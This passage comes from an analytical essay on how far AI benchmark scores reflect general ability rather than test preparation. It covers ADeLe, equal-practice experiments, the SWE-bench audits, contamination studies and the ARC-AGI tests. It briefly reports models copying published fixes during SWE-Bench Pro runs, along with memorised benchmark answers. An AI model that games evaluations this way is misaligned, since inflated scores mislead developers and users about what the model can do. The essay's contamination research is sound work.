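Another limitation of factor analysis is that its components depend on the models and tests in the sample, so adding a new generation of models may change them. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) avoids this by rating the questions themselves. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Most cover an ability, such as logical reasoning, or an area of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks,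 and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where a typical question has a demand level of about 2. It scored 13.3% on the hard part of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH, where some demands reach 4 or 5.

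Zhou and colleagues tested whether these ratings predict success on unfamiliar tasks by training a simple statistical predictor on them. Its score was how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored 0.84 on new questions from tasks it had seen, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but dropped to 0.79 on new tasks, and its score fell more than the ADeLe predictor's on new benchmarks.

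These results make it hard to argue that performance is purely local, since a model's results on one set of tests can be used to predict a good deal about how it will do on others. But they don't show why. If a developer had given its model practice up to level 4 on every scale and no further, the model would also succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, and ADeLe would predict this just as well.

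The ratings also support Thomson's explanation in one respect. None of the 20 benchmarks both tested the abilities its makers named over a wide range of difficulty and required little else. GPQA, for example, requires less reasoning than the easier part of OlymMATH but far more scientific knowledge, and the small reasoning model scored about the same on both. When tests with different names require some of the same abilities, that overlap alone will make their scores rise together.

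ADeLe provides one hint that gains carry over. Larger models mostly had better knowledge, while reasoning models were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, as expected, and also at questions about other people's thoughts and social situations, which surprised the researchers. Developers had trained models such as o1 largely on mathematics and programming, so that practice may have helped with social reasoning. But they may also have changed other parts of the training, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

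### Giving every model the same preparation

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) had argued that one family of models may look better than another only because it was trained more on the kind of task being tested. To make preparation more equal, Zhang and colleagues took 61 open models and, for each of their 24 benchmarks, fine-tuned a copy of every model on that benchmark's training questions. They then tested each of the resulting 1,464 models on the benchmark it was fine-tuned for.

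Kendall's tau measures how closely two tests agree when ranking the same models. It is the share of model pairs that the tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Before the extra training, tau averaged 0.52, which corresponds to agreement on about 76% of model pairs. Equal preparation raised the average to 0.76, or 88% agreement, halving the disagreements. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of variance explained by the first principal component rose from 70% to 86%.

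The common factor became stronger after every model received the same preparation. It should have weakened if it existed only because some developers prepare for everything. Much of what had looked like different talents was apparently a difference in preparation. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at Qwen models, which all come from one developer, the first component also rose, from 74% to 93%.

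Another of their results is even harder to explain by practice for tests. They measured how well base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction training, predicted text from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and a repository of scientific papers. The text was written in 2025, after all of the models were made. Models that predicted it better also tended to score higher on the benchmarks once they had been fine-tuned to prepare for them, and the two rankings agreed with an average tau of 0.78.

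The experiment's design limits what it shows about frontier models. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, a range wide enough for size alone to produce a strong common factor. Most of the tests were multiple-choice. Brief fine-tuning also cannot remove whatever a model gained from its developer's years of broader preparation.

The experiment also measures something different from an ordinary benchmark score. After equal preparation, a model's score partly reflects how much it gains from a given amount of practice, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. A model could have great potential in this sense and still do badly on any task its developer had neglected. The common factor in potential is therefore compatible with developers having to train models for each skill, although a model with more potential should need less practice.

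The method is hard to use on many recent benchmarks because they have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the fine-tuning with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training data. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, disagreed before this training and agreed much more closely after it.

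### From easy questions to hard ones

A gain might also carry over from easy questions in a subject to hard ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this using transcripts, the full records of how models solved their tasks. The researchers picked questions that the three best models of the previous six months had all answered correctly, and kept only the transcripts of correct answers. Scores on these questions could not distinguish the newer models from one another, so any useful information had to come from how they reached their answers.

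A language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used these judgments to estimate how 16 newer models would do on harder questions. Their estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline, on an ability scale estimated with item response theory. The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes that new models are on average no better than old ones. The improvement was statistically clear only in programming and cybersecurity.

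The method failed on the first reasoning models, in early 2025. It underestimated their mathematical ability by two to three units, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for other models released in the same period. When developers introduced a new way of training, how a model solved easy problems no longer reliably predicted how it would do on hard ones.

This evidence favours some generality, since a model that had only memorised easy answers would be unlikely to solve easy problems in a way that predicted success on hard ones. But the easy and hard questions came from the same subject. If a developer had bought a lot of programming practice for its model, the model would probably write better solutions to easy problems and also solve more hard ones.

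### What would settle the question

All these studies compare models that already differ in many ways. To find out whether training on one task improves performance on another, researchers need to change the training and keep everything else the same. They could take two copies of a model and train one on accounting exercises and the other on an equal amount of ordinary text, then test both on private questions in accounting, law and biology. If the first copy did better in law or biology, the cause would be either the accounting exercises or chance, and repeating the experiment with several pairs of copies would largely rule out chance.

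The same approach would work in pretraining. Researchers could use the selection method from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* to choose text that matches half of a group of benchmarks, then measure how much the model improves on the other half.

Because of the Y-axis problem, percentage points would be a poor measure of the result. A better measure would be the amount of direct practice that has the same effect. If 1,000 accounting exercises improve a model's legal work as much as 300 legal exercises would, then each accounting exercise is 30% as effective as a legal one. Values close to zero for most pairs of unlike tasks would mean that developers do have to train skills one at a time. If values were high even between subjects with little in common, that would mean most training raises a general ability. The answer may well lie in between and differ for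 small and large models, so an experiment on a small open model would not settle the question for frontier models.

Epoch AI suggests a cheaper test that needs no new training. Researchers could find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether scores on it follow the general component. If they did, preparation for that task would be a very unlikely explanation. But people outside the companies do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot be sure that a task is unusual. The tests that attract attention are also often the ones leading models do badly on, which would make carry-over look rarer than it is. Developers are in the best position to answer the question because they know what went into their models and already have the computing power to train matched copies.

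## How much of a gain is preparation for the test?

Outside researchers don't have matched copies of a model, trained with and without preparation for a test, so they have to estimate from finished models how much preparation adds to a score. They also have to separate the effects of practice and memorization, because practice on a type of task gives a model a real but possibly narrow skill, while memorizing particular answers gives it none.

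### Older and newer models after the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, to find out why newer ones did better on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports from around then begin to mention practices such as adding instruction and question-answering material to pretraining. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the formula

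accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where r is the score from guessing and C is training compute. Scores start to rise above guessing when log C reaches c, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same compute.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K, and fitted the formula again. As a check, they also gave practice only to copies of the older models, to see whether this would reproduce the newer models' lead.

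| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models over older ones, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Equal practice removed almost all of the newer models' lead, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Giving practice only to the older models produced a lead of about the same size.

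Memorised questions explain little of this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. In the standard form of these tests, the model does not see the possible answers listed together, and newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both forms. They were apparently better at multiple choice, and did not necessarily know more.

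Practice also changes where sudden jumps appear. The older models scored near chance on MMLU until training compute reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a twentieth as much, and increased more smoothly after that. Scoring the original models with the Brier score had not removed the jump. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models may therefore be present in smaller ones that have not practiced the task enough to show them.

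These models are all old and far weaker than today's best. The study also compares models at equal compute. Even after equal practice, accuracy rose closely with compute, so the results are not evidence against gains from larger training runs. The progress that seemed to come from better methods shrank to about a sixth of its size after the adjustment. Ho and colleagues' estimate of yearly savings in compute could be inflated in the same way.

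In 2024, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at Scale AI produced GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k. Several families of models did, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both. Comparing the two scores cannot detect practice on the task type, however, because practice on school mathematics would raise both. The leading models' advantage could therefore still come mostly from practice.

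*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* repeats the equal-practice experiment with more recent mathematics models. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared when every model, including the base model, was given the same short preparation. Each model learned from a single problem with its answer, then practised on the benchmark's questions without the answers, treating its most frequent answer to each question as correct.

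Such brief preparation is unlikely to have taught the base model much new mathematics, so most of the 27 points probably came from ability it already had but had not shown. One fine-tuned version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, did keep a consistent lead. It had learned from the output of a stronger model, which suggests that this kind of training can add something that brief preparation does not.

### SWE-bench and its Verified version

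For frontier models, the fullest record of preparation and faulty tests comes from SWE-bench, a series of programming benchmarks that began in 2023. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported in an open-source program and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, or change to the code. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and that everything else still works.

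The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. SWE-agent, an early system, solved 12.5% of them. But programmers had written the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests sometimes rejected other correct fixes. Other errors favoured the models. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues in which about a third of successful patches were for tasks whose description or comments already contained the solution.

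In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. Many of these were small jobs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

Developers soon reported scores on Verified with almost every major model. After large early gains, progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Someone following these scores could have concluded that AI was running into difficulty with programming.

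### What the first audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a different explanation. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail.

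The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, not to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If models could not fairly solve any of them, the noise ceiling was at most 83.6%, less than three points above the leading score of 80.9%. The slowdown was therefore poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

Models could also pass some flawed tasks unfairly. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, involving the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

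OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

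OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified after concluding that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The audit proves that exposure happened but doesn't measure how many points it added, since a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out.

### What familiarity was worth

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect by disguising the programs. They consistently renamed files and functions, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite", reworded the descriptions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The bug and the tests stayed the same.

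Scores on Verified fell by 6.0, 8.4 and 11.2 points for the three models tested on the full benchmark, and new names alone caused more than half of each drop. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. This supports their explanation, but the sample is small. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would have been only four or five tasks, and random variation could mask a difference that small.

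Much of what the models lost was familiarity with the programs, which is different from memory of the answers. On one Django task, a model wrote the same patch in both versions but took 217 actions instead of 37. An engineer who had worked on Django for years would also find a bug there faster than a newcomer. This familiarity helps with real work on Django, but not with work on a company's private software.

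Besides failing some good patches, Verified's tests passed some bad ones, which also inflated scores. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for half of the tasks in Verified. About one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems failed the new tests, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The new tests checked only whether a patch was correct, not whether a project's maintainers would accept it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would accept only about half of the patches that passed the original tests.

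### SWE-Bench Pro and its rapid climb

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes several defences against contamination. The 731 public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The designers hoped this would discourage developers from training on the tasks. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code, and Scale AI keeps a further 858 unpublished to check for overfitting.

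The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also larger. A typical solution changes 107 lines in about four files, while 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified needed changes to only one or two lines. When models that scored over 70% on Verified were tested on SWE-Bench Pro, the best scored 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%.

Part of this rise came from a change in the rules. The 23.3% was the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 turns and $2 of computing per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists it at 41.8% with no limit on cost and up to 250 turns. Looser limits therefore raised the same model's score by about 16 points.

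The harness also affects scores. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a plain command-line harness and 54.7% in OpenAI's own. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Switching to OpenAI's harness added more than 12 points for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A comparison between a launch score and a later record can easily include gains like these.

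GPT-5 at medium effort scored lower on the startups' private tasks, at 14.9%. It may have had an advantage on public code, or the private tasks may be harder. One pair of scores isn't enough to tell which.

### At least ten points from broken tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after less than five months.

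If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task scores 70% on those alone. A score of 80.3% must include at least 10.3 points from broken tasks. The minimum is 7.7 points with the agents' count of 27.4% and 14.4 points with the engineers' count of 34.1%. The true figure is probably higher, because the model is likely to have missed some sound tasks.

| Share of sound tasks solved | Points from sound tasks | Points from broken tasks | Share of broken tasks passed |
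|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.0 | 10.3 | 34% |
| 90% | 63.0 | 17.3 | 58% |
| 80% | 56.0 | 24.3 | 81% |

A model can most easily pass a broken task when the task's tests check too little and accept an incomplete patch. The engineers most often named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the share at 4.1%. Even if the best model passed all of these tasks, at least 5.0 points of its score by the engineers' count, or 3.6 by the agents', came from tasks with other faults.

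Some of these points may come from good guesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two. A model that follows the instructions fails, but one that copies the style of the surrounding code might pass. A model may also have memorized the original fix, as GPT-5.2 had memorized the Django parameter. When OpenAI looked for contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

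Models could also look the answer up during the test. In some set-ups, the software came with its later history, including the fix, or the model could download the finished version. Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions in this way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the published fix on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to GitHub, the website that hosts the code, blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. Copying had therefore added 114 tasks, or about 16 points, to its score.

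### Why the whole rise was not false

Broken tasks cannot account for the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. Even if 30% of the tasks are broken and the later model passed all of them, it still earned 50.3 points from sound tasks, or 72% of the 70 available. The earlier model solved at most 33% of the sound tasks, assuming all its 23.3 points came from them, so performance on sound tasks at least doubled. If the starting point is instead the 41.8% that GPT-5 scored under looser limits, the minimum rise is much smaller, from 60% to 72%.

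These limits assume only that the audit's estimate is right. They don't rule out that models remembered or copied solutions to sound tasks.

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the public tasks and discarded 89. Their total is much higher than OpenAI's partly because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that run the grading. A second engineer checked each rewritten instruction by solving the task from the text alone. During the test, models could not reach the internet, and the researchers graded every patch on a clean copy of the program.

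Many scores went up. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and ten other systems scored between 87.2% and 99.1%. Every system had failed one group of 18 tasks before the instructions were repaired, and the leading systems each solved 15 of them afterwards. The faults had evidently hidden some ability and inflated some scores.

Scale AI has an interest in showing that its benchmark is still useful, but its researchers do not claim to have solved the problem of memorization. The programs and their fixes were public before developers trained these models, and blocking internet access doesn't remove what a model has already learned. On the repaired test, models produced correct patches for almost all of the tasks without looking anything up, but their scores don't measure how well they would do on unfamiliar programs of the same difficulty.

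### Separating preparation from ability

One direct sign of contamination is a model reciting test questions that are not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same tests, along with the reference answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8K and 9.1% of HumanEval.

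When the researchers counted every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. The adjusted score can be too low, since a model could have solved some of the recited questions anyway, or too high, since a model may remember an answer without reciting it exactly. Even so, the difference between a drop of 16.6 points and one of 1.5 is too large to ignore.

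Recitation is harder to detect in agents, but a model may reveal that it knows a hidden marking rule. One task in the command-line test Terminal-Bench asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests require each voice to stay within a certain range, which the instructions never mention. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges. When working normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts. A model could guess some of the rules, but guessing is less likely to explain the increase between versions.

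*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports results on altered versions of 89 programming tasks from DeepSWE, the benchmark that replaced SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's coding index. Other researchers had changed the requirements or starting code and updated the tests to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops could come from practice on the original tasks, but the altered versions might also be harder. To tell which, researchers would need to make similar changes to tasks that were new to the models, as Chen and colleagues did with their disguise.

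Even recent tasks may contain material that models have already seen. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 software projects created after three models' stated training cutoffs. For each model, 68 to 82 of them showed statistical signs of memorisation. About 29 would do so by chance at the study's threshold, but the rest may contain older code that the models had seen elsewhere.

A fuller experiment would combine these methods. Researchers would block access to published answers, then give an older and a newer model both familiar and newly written tasks, each in its original and disguised form. If the disguise lowered scores only on the familiar tasks, the drop would show how much having seen them before had helped. The researchers would then give both models the same practice on the task type and test them again.

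Suppose the newer model leads by 20 points on the familiar tasks. If disguising the tasks lowers its score by eight points and the older model's by two, the lead falls to 14, so six points of it came from familiarity. If giving both models equal practice then reduces the lead to five, another nine points came from preparation for the type of task. Those nine points would still be useful to a customer whose work resembles the test. The remaining five would be the clearest reason to expect the newer model to do better on other work.

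## Do tests designed to resist preparation hold out?

Some researchers have tried to design tests on which preparation would not help, rather than estimate afterwards how much it added to a score. The two best-known attempts are the Winograd Schema Challenge, from 2010, and the ARC-AGI series, which began in 2019. Scores on the Winograd challenge and the first ARC-AGI test stayed low for years and then rose very quickly. Scores on the two later ARC-AGI tests stayed low for about a year or less.

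### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque wanted a better test of machine intelligence than the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. His best-known question is what "it" refers to in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

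A simple rule, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, would get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. The test used one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a program following that rule would score about 50%, no better than guessing. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could answer from words that often appear together. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it was going so fast", the link between "racecar" and "fast" reveals the answer. The remaining questions seemed to require knowledge of the world, such as the fact that large things don't fit into small containers.

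For years, programs did badly on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes its only competition, held in 2016 with 60 related pronoun questions. The best of six systems scored 58%. Most of the other systems contained just the knowledge needed for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. In 2018 a system reached 57.1% on the original questions, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Researchers then fine-tuned pretrained language models on similar sentences, and scores rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November.

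In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the questions, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could beat the test. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, built the first system to do much better than chance. He and his co-authors, including Davis, concluded that the sceptics had been right and that success on these sentences is not a substitute for common sense.

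The test also had faults. Other researchers found that simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 standard questions. A program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so word associations could explain a score like the one from 2018, but not 90%. Kocijan and colleagues also cite Elazar and colleagues, who blamed high scores on lax marking, remaining clues in the questions, and knowledge that models had picked up from their training text. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for all three. The last is not clearly a fault, though, since people also learn about suitcases from experience.

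### ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet released the first ARC-AGI test in November 2019, alongside his paper defining intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the solver must draw light-blue diamonds symmetrically around red lines after seeing only two examples. The solver has two attempts and gets no credit unless every cell is correct.

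Each task has its own rule, so a memorised answer to one is useless for the next. The rules draw only on ideas people acquire very early in life, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, so reading more text should not help much. Official scores come from private tasks.

These defences worked better against memorisation than against search. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced all the examples. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step rules and 10 billion five-step rules, so the method works only if the rules are short. Many of them were short, and Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning.

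Language models made little difference at first. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the record on ARC-AGI-1 rose only to about 34%. The record reached 55.5% in the 2024 contest. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to test-time training, in which a system briefly fine-tunes its model on a task's own examples before answering.

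The largest jump came in December 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private tasks within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He pointed out that OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%.

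OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the result did not show how much the training had helped. The highest score also cost about $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for about $12 per task. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the lower cost mostly to fewer parallel attempts.

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as ARC-AGI-1 but with more complicated rules. Many tasks need several steps that each depend on the one before, or a rule that changes with context, so blind search takes far more computation. The tasks also take people longer, about five minutes on average compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize (2025) included a task only if at least two people had solved it. The average person who took the test scored 60%, so the "100%" shown on charts as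 human performance is the share of tasks that a group of people can solve between them.

The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03% and cost $0.20 per task. A team from NVIDIA built it using a small model and hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Commercial models scored much higher but cost much more. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%, at $13.62 per task.

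ARC Prize wanted entrants to reach 85% cheaply and openly, so it required them to publish their code and run their systems on limited hardware without internet access, which ruled out the leading commercial models. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The result earned Chen the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

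*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, separately write programs to transform the grid and test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects and revises their answers. Much of the work went into making the model faster and shrinking it to fit on four modest processors. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices working together rather than to a single breakthrough.

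#### How developers could prepare for unique puzzles

Developers can prepare a model for a private set of unique puzzles if they can generate enough similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on its third test, describes how this works. A developer asks a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of repetitions, most private puzzles will resemble puzzles the model was trained on. The model then has little to work out during the test, like the multiplication program that had stored nearly every pair of numbers.

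The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either deliberately or by accident. Its evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received grids of digits with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. The model had evidently learned from ARC-AGI material, although this does not show how much that knowledge raised its score.

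### ARC-AGI-3

The third test, released on 25 March 2026, replaces puzzles with simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block move, and eventually discover that the block has to reach a particular shape. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

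The foundation set up a small studio to make the games and took several precautions against preparation and luck. Designers checked that random play almost never succeeded on levels after the introductory one. They also treated two games as too similar if one short program could solve both. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and intentionally use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less.

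#### Scoring by number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Ten people try each game. For each level, the baseline h is the number of actions taken by a middle-ranking player among those who finished it. If the model takes a actions, then, apart from a small cap that limits the reward for beating people, its score for the level is

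level score = (h ÷ a)²

With a baseline of 20 actions, the results are as follows.

| Actions the model takes | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |

Thinking does not count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. Testers stop a run when the model has used five times as many actions as people need. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

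A low score can therefore mean that a model finished levels inefficiently or that it never finished the later ones. A model that finished every level but used about 3.6 times as many actions as people would score 7.8%. A model that matched people on the first two of five levels in every game and got no further would score 20%.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score means that people can solve every game, since at least two of the ten players completed each one. But OpenAI estimates from the published game records that the average human tester would score 48%.

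#### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model on the official test, at 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released in the spring, also scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly. In the table, the standard harness lets a model keep only its own notes between moves, while the provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning.

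| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves.

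ARC Prize also runs a contest for open systems on this test, with the same ban on internet access. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, according to Faisal, but the $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

### Is a better harness preparation for the test?

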